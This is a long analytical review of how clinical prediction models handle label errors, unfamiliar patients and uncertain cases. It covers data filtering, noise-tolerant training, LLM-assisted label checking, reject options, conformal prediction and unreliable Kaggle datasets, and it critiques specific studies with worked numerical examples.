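Smith and colleagues tested only on records from the same datasets, but a hospital needs to know how a model performs on patients from elsewhere. Seedat and colleagues trained models on one hospital's data and tested them at another. In their 2025 paper on filtering and rejection, Valeriano and colleagues write that removing difficult records generally improved accuracy in these tests, though not in every case. They object that both studies concentrated on overall accuracy, which can hide losses in the rarer class. In an earlier study, they found that the gains from filtering do not always carry over to external data.

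The 2025 paper provides a further test. Its filter is part of a system with a reject option, but Valeriano's team also report what it does alone. In one task, the model predicted which dengue patients would need a hospital bed. It learned from 29,920 Brazilian cases from 2023, and the test set was 14,345 cases from early 2024. In the other, it predicted which requests for a specialist consultation a doctor would approve, and the test set was a random tenth of the requests. The accuracies below follow from the recall they report for each class:

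| Task | Filter | Accuracy | Average confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dengue | None | 77.1% | 86.7% |
| Dengue | Hardest 10% of each class | 76.6% | 95.5% |
| Specialist requests | None | 70.7% | 60.0% |
| Specialist requests | Hardest 35% of each class | 69.8% | 94.9% |

Filtering barely changed accuracy but greatly increased the models' average confidence, which equals accuracy when probabilities are well calibrated. The dengue model's average confidence exceeded its accuracy by about 19 percentage points with the filter, compared with 10 without it. For the specialist requests, average confidence was 11 points below accuracy without the filter and 25 points above it with the filter.

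Valeriano and her co-authors present higher confidence as a benefit of filtering. But in the blood-marker calculation, confidence rises without any improvement in the model, because the filter removes the patients whose outcomes contradict the model's predictions. Valeriano's team did adjust the predicted probabilities to match outcomes in the training data, but presumably after the filter had removed the hard-to-classify patients from those data.

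A third task tested a model trained at one São Paulo hospital on 185 COVID-19 patients at another. After a filter had removed about 31% of the training records, the model was right for about 70% of the new patients, with an average confidence of 94%. A doctor who trusted that confidence would expect the model to be wrong for about one patient in 16, when it was wrong for nearly one in three.

### A language model as the filter

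A filter that uses only the dataset cannot distinguish a wrong label from a surprising outcome, but one that also uses clinical rules might. Salari and Kshirsagar (2026), in *LLM-Assisted Label Noise Correction for EEG-Based Sleep Stage Classification*, tried this with LLaMA 3.1, an eight-billion-parameter language model. Despite the title, their method deletes suspect labels rather than correcting them.

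They trained a small network to recognise sleep stages from one channel of brain activity, then selected the 30-second segments of training data on which its confidence was below 50%, about 3% of the total. They used the language model to assess whether the human label for each segment was reliable, giving it the strength of five frequency bands, the neighbouring stages, the network's prediction and the official scoring rules.

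| Confidence below which the language model checked a label | Share of training data deleted | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No check | 0% | 81.8% |
| 50% | 1.4% | 84.6% |
| 70% | 5.8% | 80.5% |

The lower threshold improved accuracy by 2.8 percentage points, a large gain for deleting so little. The higher one made the network worse than no filtering did, probably because it deleted too many correct labels.

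It is unclear how much of the gain came from the language model's knowledge of sleep. The model rejected 96% of the REM labels it checked and only 0.1% of the deep-sleep labels, so for these two stages it acted almost like a fixed rule. REM improved most, even though the model had no data on eye movements or muscle tone, which human scorers use to recognise that stage. Salari and Kshirsagar did not compare their method with deleting every low-confidence label, or the same number of labels at random, so a much simpler filter might have done as well. Each half-minute had only one expert label, so they could not check how many of the deleted labels were wrong.

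### Training methods that tolerate wrong labels

Tolerant training leaves the dataset intact and changes how the algorithm learns from it. At its best, this needs no expert and no list of suspects, and protects the network from memorising mistakes late in training. LNMBench, the December 2025 benchmark by Ma and colleagues, compares ten such methods with ordinary training on seven sets of medical images. It covers three noise patterns: uniform errors, artificial errors that depend on the image, and errors that arose in practice. Four of the methods show the range of approaches:

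- Co-teaching trains two networks at once. Each picks the images whose labels it finds easiest to fit and passes them to the other.
- DivideMix separates probably correct labels from suspicious ones, then replaces the suspicious ones with the networks' own predictions.
- SCE (symmetric cross-entropy) adds a second penalty that has an upper limit, so that labels the network finds almost impossible do not dominate training.
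- CDR restricts how far the network can adjust the parameters that mainly serve to fit wrong labels.

The table gives accuracy at the end of training. The first column has artificial errors, and the other three have real ones:

| Method | Bowel tissue, 50% wrong | Retinas, labelled by community health workers | Retinas, Kaggle collection | Chest X-rays, labelled by software |
|---|---|---|---|---|
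| Ordinary training | 56.5% | 46.4% | 65.6% | 37.1% |
| Co-teaching | 86.5% | 38.3% | 62.4% | 35.3% |
| DivideMix | 82.4% | 41.1% | 54.0% | 21.2% |
| SCE | 56.2% | 56.0% | 65.9% | 40.5% |
| CDR | 59.1% | 50.8% | 67.9% | 38.0% |

Co-teaching raised accuracy by 30 percentage points with artificial errors, but did worse than ordinary training on all three datasets with real errors. Only SCE and CDR beat ordinary training on all three, mostly by small margins.

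Ma and colleagues trace the failure of Co-teaching to rare classes. An image of a rare disease is hard to fit even if its label is correct, so the method treats it as an error. In a set of skin images with 20% artificial errors, Co-teaching discarded every correctly labelled image of two rare classes early in training, then recognised no images of either class in the test. On the retinas labelled by health workers, it failed completely on the two most severe grades of diabetic eye disease, which are the most important for screening to detect. Co-teaching is in effect a filter that runs during training, and it would treat the eight deteriorations in the normal group in the same way. It also has to be given the share of labels that are wrong, which hospitals rarely know.

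Stopping ordinary training early is a simpler alternative. On the retinal images labelled by health workers, ordinary training reached 59.4% when the stopping point was chosen using a validation set with equally unreliable labels. None of the ten methods matched that, whether they were trained to the end or stopped in the same way. On the Kaggle retinal images, early stopping gave 67.2%, about as good as the best methods. On the chest X-rays, early stopping did worse than training to the end, while SCE reached 38.2% and another method, VolMinNet, reached 39.4%.

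Separate thresholds for common and rare classes may repair part of the damage. When Ma and colleagues made this change and two others to a method called DISC, its final accuracy rose from 45.2% to 57.2% on the first set of retinas and from 31.4% to 40.7% on the chest X-rays. They developed and tested the changes on the same three datasets, so the gains may be smaller elsewhere. They also left methods designed specifically for medical images out of the comparison, because no public code was available.

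Selecting records during training can work with real errors. *Federated Medical Image Segmentation under Real-World Label Noise* (Bujotzek, Bounias and colleagues, 2026) compared methods for outlining organs and tumours when several hospitals train a shared model without exchanging patient data. The errors were mostly real disagreements between the people who had drawn the outlines. FedSelect, which chooses both images and hospitals, did best overall, but averaging the hospitals' models remained competitive.

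### LiNC and its trust scores

Moturu, Taati and Goldenberg (2026), in *LiNC*, describe a recent method that also produces a list of suspect labels. It gives each training image a trust value α, which starts at 1. The network then learns from a mixture of the recorded label and its own prediction:

target = α × recorded label + (1 − α) × prediction

Training adjusts α along with the network. If p is the network's predicted probability for the recorded label, trust falls when −ln p, the "surprise" of the label, is greater than the average surprise calculated from the network's predictions for that image. After five passes through the data, LiNC sorts the trust values into three groups: noisy, ambiguous and clean. For images in the noisy group, it first uses the network's predicted probabilities as the target and later replaces the label with the most likely class. It does not relabel the other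 two groups.

Moturu and colleagues added uniform label errors to ten sets of medical images. With half the labels wrong, average accuracy at the end of training was 80.2% with LiNC and 58.8% without it. With 10% wrong, the average gain was only 2.2 percentage points, and on the bowel tissue images LiNC lowered final accuracy from 95.4% to 91.5%. When they compared each network at its best point in training, the average gain over all error rates was 1.3 points. LiNC therefore mainly prevents memorisation late in training. This is still useful because a hospital without correct labels can't identify the best point.

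In one set of abdominal CT images with 20% wrong labels, the trust values separated wrong labels from correct ones with an AUC of 0.98, compared with 0.80 for Data-IQ. But these were random errors in the names of organs, which look quite different from one another. Applied to patients from the blood-marker example, the rule for trust gives this:

| Patient | Probability of the recorded label | Surprise | Expected surprise | Trust |
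|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal marker, stayed well | 99% | 0.01 | 0.06 | Rises |
| Normal marker, deteriorated | 1% | 4.61 | 0.06 | Falls quickly |
| Raised marker, stayed well | 60% | 0.51 | 0.67 | Rises |
| Raised marker, deteriorated | 40% | 0.92 | 0.67 | Falls slowly |

The eight patients who deteriorated with a normal marker would very likely end up in the noisy group, and LiNC would relabel them as having stayed well. The 72 in the raised group might avoid relabelling by being classed as ambiguous, depending on the settings. Moturu and colleagues acknowledge that real ambiguity can lower trust, and that errors may be more common for rare classes and underrepresented patients. They also note that the method always produces three groups, even if no label is wrong. They have not yet tested it on real label errors.

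### Where expert time goes furthest

Expert review is the only treatment that can add facts the dataset lacks, such as a nurse's note or a second scan. It is also the most expensive, so it matters which records experts review first. In the opening example, an expert who checked the 24 suspect records would find all 16 errors, compared with an average of 0.4 errors in 24 records chosen at random from the whole hospital.

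Zhu, Zhang and Ren (2026), in *Model-agnostic information transfer and fusion for classification with label noise*, start from a common situation, in which a hospital has many records with unreliable labels and a few that experts have checked. The checked records supply estimates of the two error rates in the earlier formula for recorded risk, a for false events and b for missed ones. A true risk of 50% then appears in the unreliable data as

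(1 + a − b) / 2

In the earlier example, where staff miss 30% of deteriorations, the dividing line moves to 35%, so the patient whose 60% risk appeared as 42% is now classified correctly.

Because a and b are only estimates, the method leaves a margin around the line. With a margin of five percentage points, for example, it would label patients automatically if their recorded risk was below 30% or above 40%. For patients in between, the hospital can ask experts to label the most informative cases, or let the method assign provisional labels that reflect the uncertainty. Zhu and colleagues report better results than existing methods in diagnosing pneumonia from chest X-rays.

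The automatic labels give each patient the more likely outcome, which suits a yes-or-no decision in which both kinds of error are equally bad. However, once the method was sure of the raised group, it would label all 180 patients as having stayed well, and a model trained on those labels would estimate their risk at zero. Expert labels avoid this problem, but in the raised group they would only confirm what the hospital had already recorded. Expert review of patients near the dividing line is worthwhile if their labels are doubtful, and much less so if only their outcomes were hard to predict.

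Reviewing the most suspicious records also misses systematic errors. In the earlier example of transfers to intensive care, the hospital recorded nine deteriorations among 90 frail patients and missed another 27. A model trained on these labels gives frail patients a 10% risk, so the nine correct labels have a hardness of 0.9 and the 27 wrong ones a hardness of 0.1. An expert starting with the hardest records would check the nine correct labels first and might never reach the wrong ones. A filter would delete the nine, and LiNC would treat them as suspect. A random sample of frail patients would reveal the problem quickly, since 30% of their labels are wrong. This is a good reason to choose at least some records for expert review at random.

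Experts can be wrong too, as the disagreement among the Glasgow consultants suggests, and sometimes the problem is how the label is defined. Valeriano, Kiffer and Lorena (2024), in *Improving models performance in a data-centric approach applied to the healthcare domain*, examined 1,432 COVID-19 patients and classed a case as severe if the patient died or spent at least 14 days in hospital. Among the patients classed as not severe, those who were easy to classify had mostly left within eight days, and those who were hard to classify had generally stayed more than ten. The severe patients who were hard to classify clustered around 15 days. Patients who go home on days 13 and 15 may be equally ill but get opposite labels, and an expert could not correct either label because both fit the definition.

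The researchers kept these patients and tried other definitions of severe, moving the cut-off between seven and 30 days and also counting only deaths. The models ranked patients better as the cut-off rose, and best when only death counted as severe. With that definition, however, a smaller share of the patients they flagged were truly severe, partly because deaths were rarer than long stays. A model built on that definition may also predict more accurately who will die, but the hospital can no longer use it to predict who will need a bed for three weeks.

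## Can a model decline to judge patients its data do not support?

A hospital can use a reject option for ambiguous patients, leaving the decision to a clinician, because correcting wrong labels does not make these patients predictable. Researchers also call this selective prediction or deferral. The acceptance rate is the share of patients who still get a prediction.

### When a referral is worth its cost

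A referral takes up a clinician's time, and the clinician may be wrong too. Suppose that a miss costs 10 points, a false alarm 1 and a referral 0.3. For a patient with risk p, flagging costs 1 − p on average and not flagging costs 10p. The hospital should refer her if even the cheaper of the two costs more than a referral:

min(10p, 1 − p) > 0.3

This is true for risks between 3% and 70%.

| Marker | Risk | Cost of flagging | Cost of not flagging | Cheapest choice |
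|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very low | 100% | 0 | 10 | Flag |
| Normal | 1% | 0.99 | 0.1 | Do not flag |
| Raised | 40% | 0.6 | 4 | Refer |
| High | 100% | 0 | 10 | Flag |

Without referrals, the policy with the lowest penalty flags the raised group and incurs 188 points per 1,000 patients: 80 for the eight misses in the normal group and 108 for the false alarms. Referring the 180 raised patients incurs 54 points instead of 108, which lowers the total to 134. If the penalty for a referral were more than about 0.91 points, referring would not be worthwhile at any level of risk.

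Nicora, Rios and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating pointwise reliability of machine learning prediction*, trace the idea of deriving a reject threshold from the penalty for rejection back to 1970. If a miss and a false alarm each carry a penalty of 1 point, the rule becomes a confidence threshold, and a referral penalty of 0.3 means referring everyone with a confidence below 70%. Many systems use a confidence threshold, but it selects the wrong patients when the two errors have very different penalties. In the example, the model should refer a patient with a 5% risk despite its 95% confidence, and flag a patient with a 75% risk despite its lower confidence of 75%.

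Rejection also changes which patients remain in the evaluation. In the example, the most accurate rule based on the true risks is right for 92% of all patients, and for 99% of those who remain after the raised group is referred to a clinician. But the AUC falls from 0.91 to 0.86, because 72 of the 100 patients who deteriorated are no longer counted, and the eight with a normal marker make up a larger share of the remaining 28.

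In *An Empirical Analysis of Calibration and Selective Prediction*, Lechuga López, Shamout and Rudner (2026) predicted 25 conditions in intensive-care patients from health records and chest X-rays, and rejected the most uncertain predictions. Their main model had an AUC of 0.739 without rejection and 0.705 when averaged over different acceptance rates. They attribute the drop to poor calibration, especially for rare conditions, where the model's predictions were often confident and wrong. But they measured calibration separately for patients with and without each condition, and by that measure even the true risks in the example look wrong, because the 72 raised patients who deteriorated had a predicted risk of 40% and an event rate of 100%. Class overlap may therefore explain part of what they found.

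Giving more weight to rare conditions in training raised the averaged AUC to 0.764, but more than doubled the overall calibration error.

### High confidence far from the data

A model's confidence can reveal class overlap because a model trained on many similar patients with different outcomes predicts a middling risk for them. Where the training data include few similar patients, the predicted risk depends on the shape of the model and need not be middling.

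The decision tree from earlier gives the four patients with very low markers a risk of 1.5%, so its confidence is 98.5%. Under the cost rule, the estimated cost of not flagging them is only 0.15 points each, so the hospital does not refer them. All four deteriorate, which costs 40 points. Logistic regression estimates their risk at 0.06%, so its confidence is even higher.

*Trust Issues* (Ulmer, Meijerink and Cinà, 2020) explains why neural networks can be confident about patients unlike any in their training data. A classifier divides feature space with boundaries, and the regions on either side can extend indefinitely. Confidence is low near a boundary and high elsewhere, including where there are no training patients. A common remedy is to train several networks and treat their disagreement as uncertainty. Their boundaries differ slightly, which widens the uncertain strip between the classes,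 but the networks may still all agree far from the data.

### Recognising unfamiliar patients

A useful measure of uncertainty should be higher for patients whom the training data represent poorly, as *Uncertainty estimation for classification and risk prediction on medical tabular data* (2020) points out. Ulmer and his co-authors tested whether this held for models that predicted death in hospital from the first 48 hours of intensive care, using about 21,000 stays at a Boston hospital (the MIMIC-III database) and 38,000 at many American hospitals (the eICU database). Most of the models predicted death well, with an AUC of about 0.84.

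The researchers then measured detection with a second AUC, the probability that an unfamiliar patient gets a higher uncertainty score than a familiar one. To imitate corrupted data, they multiplied one feature at a time by 10, 100, 1,000 or 10,000. For most models, detection became harder as the values became more extreme, when it should have become easier. The AUC fell well below 0.5, so these models were more confident about the corrupted records than about the real ones.

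Another test left whole groups of patients out of the training data to see whether the models would be less certain about them. The methods flagged newborns as unfamiliar but almost none of the other groups, which included patients with epilepsy, thyroid disease or kidney failure. Models trained without emergency admissions predicted death in these patients with an AUC of only 0.71–0.74, yet their uncertainty scores barely distinguished emergency patients from the rest.

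*Unmasking the Chameleons* (Azizmalayeri, Abu-Hanna and Ciná, 2023) is a larger comparison of 24 detection methods. Seven model the training data directly, and the other 17 use the outputs or internal values of a trained classifier. The table gives the detection AUC of two methods of the first type, an autoencoder and a normalising flow, which learns to transform the data into a bell curve.

| Training patients | Unfamiliar patients | Autoencoder | Flow |
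|---|---|---|---|
| eICU | MIMIC-IV | 0.97 | 1.00 |
| eICU, white | eICU, other ethnic groups | 0.55 | 0.61 |
| eICU, over 70 | eICU, younger | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| MIMIC-IV | eICU | 1.00 | 0.87 |
| MIMIC-IV, cardiovascular unit | MIMIC-IV, other units | 0.79 | 0.32 |
| MIMIC-IV, over 70 | MIMIC-IV, younger | 0.57 | 0.52 |

Both methods easily recognised patients from the other database but did little better than chance at recognising a different age group from the same database. The flow's score of 0.32 means it usually rated patients from the other units as more familiar than those it had trained on.

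Among the methods that use a classifier, those that measure distance to the training data did best. When the training data came from MIMIC-IV, methods based on confidence did worse than chance with two of the three types of network. With the third, a transformer, all the methods beat chance on patients from the other database.

A model can still make accurate predictions for unfamiliar patients. In the study by Ulmer and colleagues, the two databases hardly overlapped in feature space, but models trained on one predicted deaths well in the other. A perfect detector of unfamiliar patients would have referred everyone in the second database unnecessarily. Conversely, many younger patients have the same vital signs as older ones, so a detector that fails to distinguish them may do no harm. These benchmarks measure whether a method can identify where a patient came from, but a hospital also needs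 to know whether the prediction is wrong.

*Advancing Out-of-Distribution Detection via Local Neuroplasticity* (2025) tests a new detector on the same kinds of eICU groups, and *CCD* (2026) addresses out-of-distribution detection for tabular foundation models.

### Density and local fit

Nicora and colleagues count a model's prediction for a new patient as reliable only if it passes two tests. The patient must be close to the training data (the density principle), and the model must have been accurate for the training patients most similar to the new one (the local fit principle).

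For density, they use a simple score:

density score = 1 − (features outside the training borders) / (all features)

A patient with two of 20 features outside the borders scores 0.9. Local fit is measured as the model's accuracy on the k training patients most similar to the new patient. In a simulated example, this accuracy had to be at least 75%.

The blood marker example shows why both tests are useful. Suppose k is 5 and the tree flags anyone with a risk above 50%. A new patient has a very low marker, and her five nearest neighbours include the four earlier patients with very low markers. The tree was wrong about those four and right about the fifth, so its local accuracy is 20% and the hospital refers her. If the training data had contained no patients with very low markers, all five neighbours would come from the normal group, where the tree is nearly always right, and she would pass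 the local fit test. But she would fail the density test because her marker would lie outside the training range.

Local fit is a less dependable test for overlap when it uses so few neighbours. The tree is correct for 60% of patients with a raised marker, but about a third of these patients would by chance have at least four neighbours out of five who stayed well, and so would pass the 75% test. A larger k would reduce this problem, but would also add more normal patients to the neighbourhood of a patient with a very low marker.

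Nicora's team tried the method on intensive-care patients from MIMIC-III. They trained a random forest only on men, to imitate a dataset with a missing group, and tested it on 3,166 patients, about 72% of them women. They compared the two principles with a threshold on the forest's own uncertainty:

| Predictions | Patients | Deaths predicted | Deaths missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
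| All | 3,166 | 31 | 447 | 30 |
| Reliable by density and local fit | 1,424 | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| Reliable by uncertainty | 2,139 | 0 | 129 | 0 |

The model made no errors among the 1,424 patients who passed both tests, whereas the uncertainty threshold alone let through 129 missed deaths. But only eight of these patients died, compared with 15% of the whole test set, so predicting survival for everyone in the group would have been 99.4% accurate. The method mainly identified patients who were very likely to survive. That could be useful on a busy ward, but clinicians would still have to assess 470 of the 478 patients who died.

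The method also accepted predictions for women almost as often as for men (44% versus 47%), even though the training data included no women. Women may resemble men closely enough on these measurements for the model to work for both, though it performed somewhat worse for women.

Nicora and colleagues acknowledge that their density test treats each feature separately. It would therefore miss a rare combination of ordinary values. The method also depends on choices such as the threshold and the number of neighbours. Comparing new patients with old ones requires access to the training data, which privacy rules may restrict.

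*Identifying unreliable predictions in clinical risk models* describes another check, which calculates a second risk estimate from summary statistics of the same training data. If the two estimates disagree, the prediction is unreliable. For the very low group, the tree's estimate of 1.5% would conflict with the observed 100%.

### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction replaces a single predicted outcome with a set of plausible ones. It works as follows:

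1. Take past patients whom the model did not train on, and give each a score of one minus the predicted probability of her actual outcome.
2. Find the cut-off that about 90% of these scores do not exceed.
3. For a new patient, keep every outcome whose score would not exceed the cut-off.

If new patients come from the same population, the set of predicted outcomes contains the true outcome at least 90% of the time on average, however poor the model is. A hospital can accept the prediction if the set contains one outcome and refer the patient if it contains both or neither.

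This average can hide failures. With the true risks in the blood-marker example, the cut-off is 0.4, so both the normal and the raised group get the single outcome "stays well". The sets are right for 92% of patients, but for only 20 of the 100 who deteriorate.

Calculating a separate cut-off for each outcome fixes this. The cut-off for deterioration rises to 0.6, so the prediction sets for patients in the raised group contain both outcomes, and these patients go to a clinician. The sets now include the correct outcome for 92 of the 100 patients who deteriorate. But a 90% target still allows ten failures per 100, and with a poorer model all four patients with very low markers could be among them. In their TabReliBench comparison, Zhao and colleagues also found that conformal correction leaves gaps between subgroups.

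Shashikumar, Wardi and colleagues (2021), in *Artificial intelligence sepsis prediction algorithm learns to say "I don't know"*, describe COMPOSER, a system that predicts sepsis (a dangerous reaction to infection). To detect unfamiliar patients, it compares each patient's data with stored examples of patients with and without sepsis before calculating a risk. If the data resemble neither group closely enough, it labels the prediction "indeterminate". In data on 515,720 patients from two American health systems, about 20% of predictions for patients without sepsis were indeterminate, as were 8% for those with it.

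In the intensive-care unit of a hospital that had supplied no training data, COMPOSER produced 0.043 false alarms per patient-hour, compared with 0.296 for a simpler neural network. Yet the share of alarms that were correct was almost the same, at 24.3% for COMPOSER and 23.0% for the simpler network. These similar shares are hard to reconcile with an 85% fall in false alarms, unless true alarms also fell or the two measures count alarms differently. COMPOSER also differs from the simpler network in other ways, so the fall cannot be attributed to the reject option alone.

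Shashikumar's team acknowledge that it is unclear how staff should treat an indeterminate patient differently from a low-risk one. They suggest dividing indeterminate cases by cause, so that staff could, for example, order more tests when data are missing.

In *Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care* (2024), Boussina, Shashikumar and colleagues studied COMPOSER in two emergency departments in San Diego. Among patients with sepsis, 10.3% died in hospital before COMPOSER was introduced and 9.5% in the five months after. They used a statistical model to predict that 11.4% would have died in those months without COMPOSER, and so estimate that it reduced mortality by 1.9 percentage points. The study had no comparison group from the same months, and mortality fell significantly at only one of the two sites. It tested the whole alert system, so it can't show how much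 the indeterminate category contributed.

### Filtering and rejection in three Brazilian studies

Valeriano and colleagues combined the filter described earlier with a reject option, in a study posted as a preprint in 2025 and published in *Machine Learning* in 2026. They trained XGBoost on the filtered records, and the system makes no prediction for a new patient if the model's confidence is below a threshold.

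To choose the two thresholds, they repeatedly set aside 30% of the training data for validation. They tried removing up to half of each class, with confidence thresholds from 50% to 100%, and looked for the combination with the lowest cost:

cost = 4 × (1 − F1) + rejection rate + (1 − average confidence)

F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, is calculated for each class and then averaged. The weight of 4 makes performance count four times as much as either of the other terms. They then retrained the model on all the training data and applied both thresholds to the unfiltered test set.

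The table shows the results for the three tasks introduced earlier. Precision and recall refer to the "positives", which are dengue patients who needed a hospital bed, specialist requests that a doctor approved, and severe COVID-19 cases. The accuracy column follows from the reported recall and acceptance rates.

| Task and method | Negatives / positives accepted | Precision | Recall | Accuracy | Average confidence |
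|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dengue, neither step | 100% / 100% | 66.4% | 85.5% | 77% | 87% |
| Dengue, rejection only | 25% / 58% | 84.3% | 97.6% | 88% | 96% |
| Dengue, both steps | 80% / 90% | 71.4% | 90.1% | 80% | 99% |
| Requests, neither step | 100% / 100% | 71.8% | 79.6% | 71% | 60% |
| Requests, rejection only | 31% / 30% | 86.4% | 90.6% | 87% | 87% |
| Requests, both steps | 92% / 92% | 74.9% | 74.1% | 71% | 97% |
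| COVID-19, neither step | 100% / 100% | 58.1% | 64.2% | 70% | 71% |
| COVID-19, rejection only | 0% / 0% | – | – | – | – |
| COVID-19, both steps | 87% / 87% | 62.5% | 69.0% | 74% | 97% |

Valeriano's team conclude that combining filtering with rejection gives the best balance. Rejection alone makes the accepted predictions more accurate but leaves most patients to the doctors. With filtering added, the system accepts far more patients and still does somewhat better than the plain model on most measures.

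The dengue figures also show how rejection can raise precision. The model correctly classified 72% of patients who did not need a bed, both without rejection and among those accepted when rejection was used. Precision rose because the system rejected three quarters of the patients who did not need a bed but fewer than half of those who did, so a larger share of the accepted patients needed one.

### What 97% confidence was worth

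The comparison is unfair to rejection without filtering, because the table uses the same confidence threshold with and without filtering. The search chose that threshold for the filtered model, whose confidence is much higher. In the COVID-19 study, the unfiltered model's confidence never reached the 88% threshold, so it rejected every patient.

A fairer test lowers the unfiltered model's threshold until it accepts the same share of patients as the combined system. The dengue study reports elsewhere that, with a threshold of 82%, the unfiltered model accepted 75% of patients and was right about 82.5% of them. With no threshold, it accepted everyone and was 77.1% accurate. If the patients added by removing the threshold were all equally hard to predict, the unfiltered model would be 80.3% accurate at the combined system's acceptance rate of 84%. The combined system was 80.4% accurate. For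 the specialist requests, the same comparison gives 71.3% for both.

This calculation probably understates the unfiltered model's accuracy, because lowering the threshold should add the easier of the remaining patients first. In the two large studies, a lower threshold therefore seems likely to have achieved at least as much as filtering did.

The COVID-19 result is slightly more favourable to filtering. With a threshold of 58%, the unfiltered model accepted 166 of the 185 patients and judged 117 of them correctly, while the combined system accepted 161 and judged 119 correctly. A difference this small could easily be due to chance.

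Filtering changes what a confidence score means. For the specialist requests, filtering alone raised the reported average confidence from 60% to 95% without improving accuracy. The 60% is probably a misprint. Confidence in a yes-or-no prediction can't be below 50%, and the unfiltered model averaged 87% on the 31% of requests it accepted, so its overall average must be at least 61%. The next row of the paper's table gives 73.7% for a different measure of certainty, and the two figures appear to have been swapped. If so, the unfiltered model's average confidence was only about three percentage points above its accuracy.

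With rejection alone, accepted predictions had an average confidence of 87% and were right 87% of the time, so a doctor could have trusted the stated confidence. After filtering, the average confidence of accepted predictions rose to 97%, but they were right only 71% of the time, which is below the 82% threshold each had to pass.

In the earlier blood-marker example, deleting the hardest 10% of each class increases the apparent risk of the group with a raised marker from 40% to 80%. Under the cost rule, the hospital refers only patients with risks between 3% and 70%, so it would now flag the whole group instead of referring it, and the reject option would miss patients it could otherwise have caught.

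The cost function does not penalise this, because it rewards confidence whether or not the predictions are right. On the dengue test data, the combined system has a cost of 0.96 and the plain model 1.06. Without the confidence term, the figures are 0.95 and 0.92, so the plain model has the lower cost. Removing the term also reverses the order for the specialist requests, but not for COVID-19. Valeriano and colleagues found that the combined system had significantly lower costs across six datasets, including three public ones, but that test used the same cost function. They call the evidence weak because there were only six datasets.

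A hospital that uses a confidence threshold should choose it by measuring accuracy among the patients the model accepts in recent, unfiltered data. It would have to repeat the measurement whenever it changed the training data, because 90% confidence may then correspond to a different accuracy.

Valeriano's team also tried rejecting patients when several XGBoost models disagreed. Without filtering, this method accepted only 38 of the 185 COVID-19 patients but was right about all of them (95% interval for accuracy: 91–100%). The team notes that even a few reliable predictions can relieve pressure on staff.

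They acknowledge that they tested only XGBoost, with fixed settings, calculated hardness only once, and did not explore other weights for the cost function. Most importantly, their rejection rule targets ambiguous patients, and they leave detecting patients unlike any in the training data to future work. Patients like the four with very low markers would therefore remain a problem.

The model for specialist requests is already in use in the Brazilian public health system, as a closely monitored beta version that automates some approvals. Valeriano and colleagues take this as a sign that their approach is effective, but they report no results from the beta version. In their test of the combined system, a doctor had approved one in three of the requests that the model would have denied. They point out that a patient can appeal a wrong denial, though this may delay treatment, while wrong approvals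 take appointments from people who need them more.

### What happens to the referred patients

The cost rule assigns a fixed cost to each referral, but the real cost depends on how well clinicians judge the referred patients. Simulations usually assume that clinicians decide as they would without a model. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2025) tested this assumption with 259 American clinicians, who chose treatments for written cases of acute respiratory failure. Each patient could have pneumonia, heart failure, chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, or any combination of these.

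The clinicians first judged three cases alone. In later cases, one group saw all the model's predictions. For the other group, the researchers hid the wrong predictions and a few correct ones, and showed the message "the model defers to you". The table covers only the diagnoses for which the researchers hid, or would have hidden, the prediction:

| | No model | Predictions shown | Predictions hidden |
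|---|---|---|---|
| Correct treatment decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Untreated, among patients who needed treatment | 31% | 41% | 42% |
| Treated, among patients who did not need it | 40% | 55% | 41% |

Hiding wrong predictions prevented the extra unnecessary treatment but not the extra missed treatment. Jabbour's team suggest that some clinicians took the message to mean that the patient did not have the disease, even though they had to confirm beforehand that it did not mean this. The diagnoses still on the screen may also have come to mind more easily. Clinicians who had used decision-support tools before showed almost no increase in missed treatments, but they also differed from the other clinicians in age and training, and the study was too small to compare subgroups reliably.

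These were written cases, and clinicians may be more careful with real patients. The researchers also used the known diagnoses to decide what to hide, so a real reject option would perform worse at that step.

Referral looks much less attractive if the clinicians' error rates also apply to the raised group. If they missed 31% of the patients who deteriorate and wrongly flagged 40% of the others, their errors alone would add a penalty of about 1.5 points per patient, or about 1.9 with the error rates seen after the message. Flagging the whole group gives a penalty of 0.6. For the penalty from referral to be as low as 0.3, clinicians would have to do far better, for example by missing 5% and wrongly flagging 17%, and their time would have to add nothing to the penalty.

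## What must be shown about the data before a model is used on patients?

Filters, expert reviews and reject options are all based on the assumption that the records describe real patients. In *Evidence of unreliable data and poor data provenance*, Gibson, White and colleagues (2026) examined two popular datasets, one on stroke and one on diabetes, for which nobody can confirm this. Both are on Kaggle, a website where anyone can share data for practice and competitions. The researchers checked the datasets against nine items on data origin from TRIPOD+AI, a reporting checklist for clinical prediction models, and neither met any of them. There was no information on when, where, why or how the data were collected.

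Gibson and colleagues nevertheless found 125 peer-reviewed studies of clinical prediction models that used them. Three of the models had evidence of clinical use, one appeared in a medical device patent, and 86 review articles cited the models. According to The Medical Republic's *AI stroke, diabetes tools built on dodgy datasets*, developers had built another 11 into computer or phone tools, and two of these were still online, both stroke risk calculators.

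The evidence of clinical use comes from the studies themselves. Retraction Watch's *‘Comically bad’ datasets used to train clinical models for stroke and diabetes* mentions three. In one, the researchers planned to use their model at a hospital in Indonesia. In another, they claimed to have diagnosed a stroke, and in the third, they said they were introducing their model at a local heart clinic. It is unclear how many patients this affected. Journals had retracted seven of the articles by July 2026, according to QUT (2026), the Queensland university where Gibson works.

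### Signs that the records may not be real

A Russian summary of the study, by Хусаинов (2026), in *В популярных медицинских наборах данных нашли признаки ненадёжности*, describes what made the researchers suspicious:

| | Stroke dataset | Diabetes dataset |
|---|---|---|
| Records | 5,110 | Exactly 100,000 |
| Odd values | Nobody older than 82; glucose values change abruptly after a certain group of patient numbers | Nearly 30,000 patients with a body mass index between 27 and 28 |
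| Gaps and repeats | Only 0.3% of values missing, nearly all of them body mass indexes | 6,939 rows that exactly repeat another row |
| Missing description | Whether a clot or a bleed caused the stroke | Whether the diabetes was type 1 or type 2 |

Most of these patterns could have an innocent cause. A study may have an age limit, and two patients can share nine values if most of them are yes-or-no answers or rounded numbers. Someone may have replaced missing body mass indexes with an average, which would produce a spike at one value. Good documentation would settle such questions, but these datasets have none. Gibson and colleagues call some of the values biologically implausible, but do not claim to have proved that anyone invented them.

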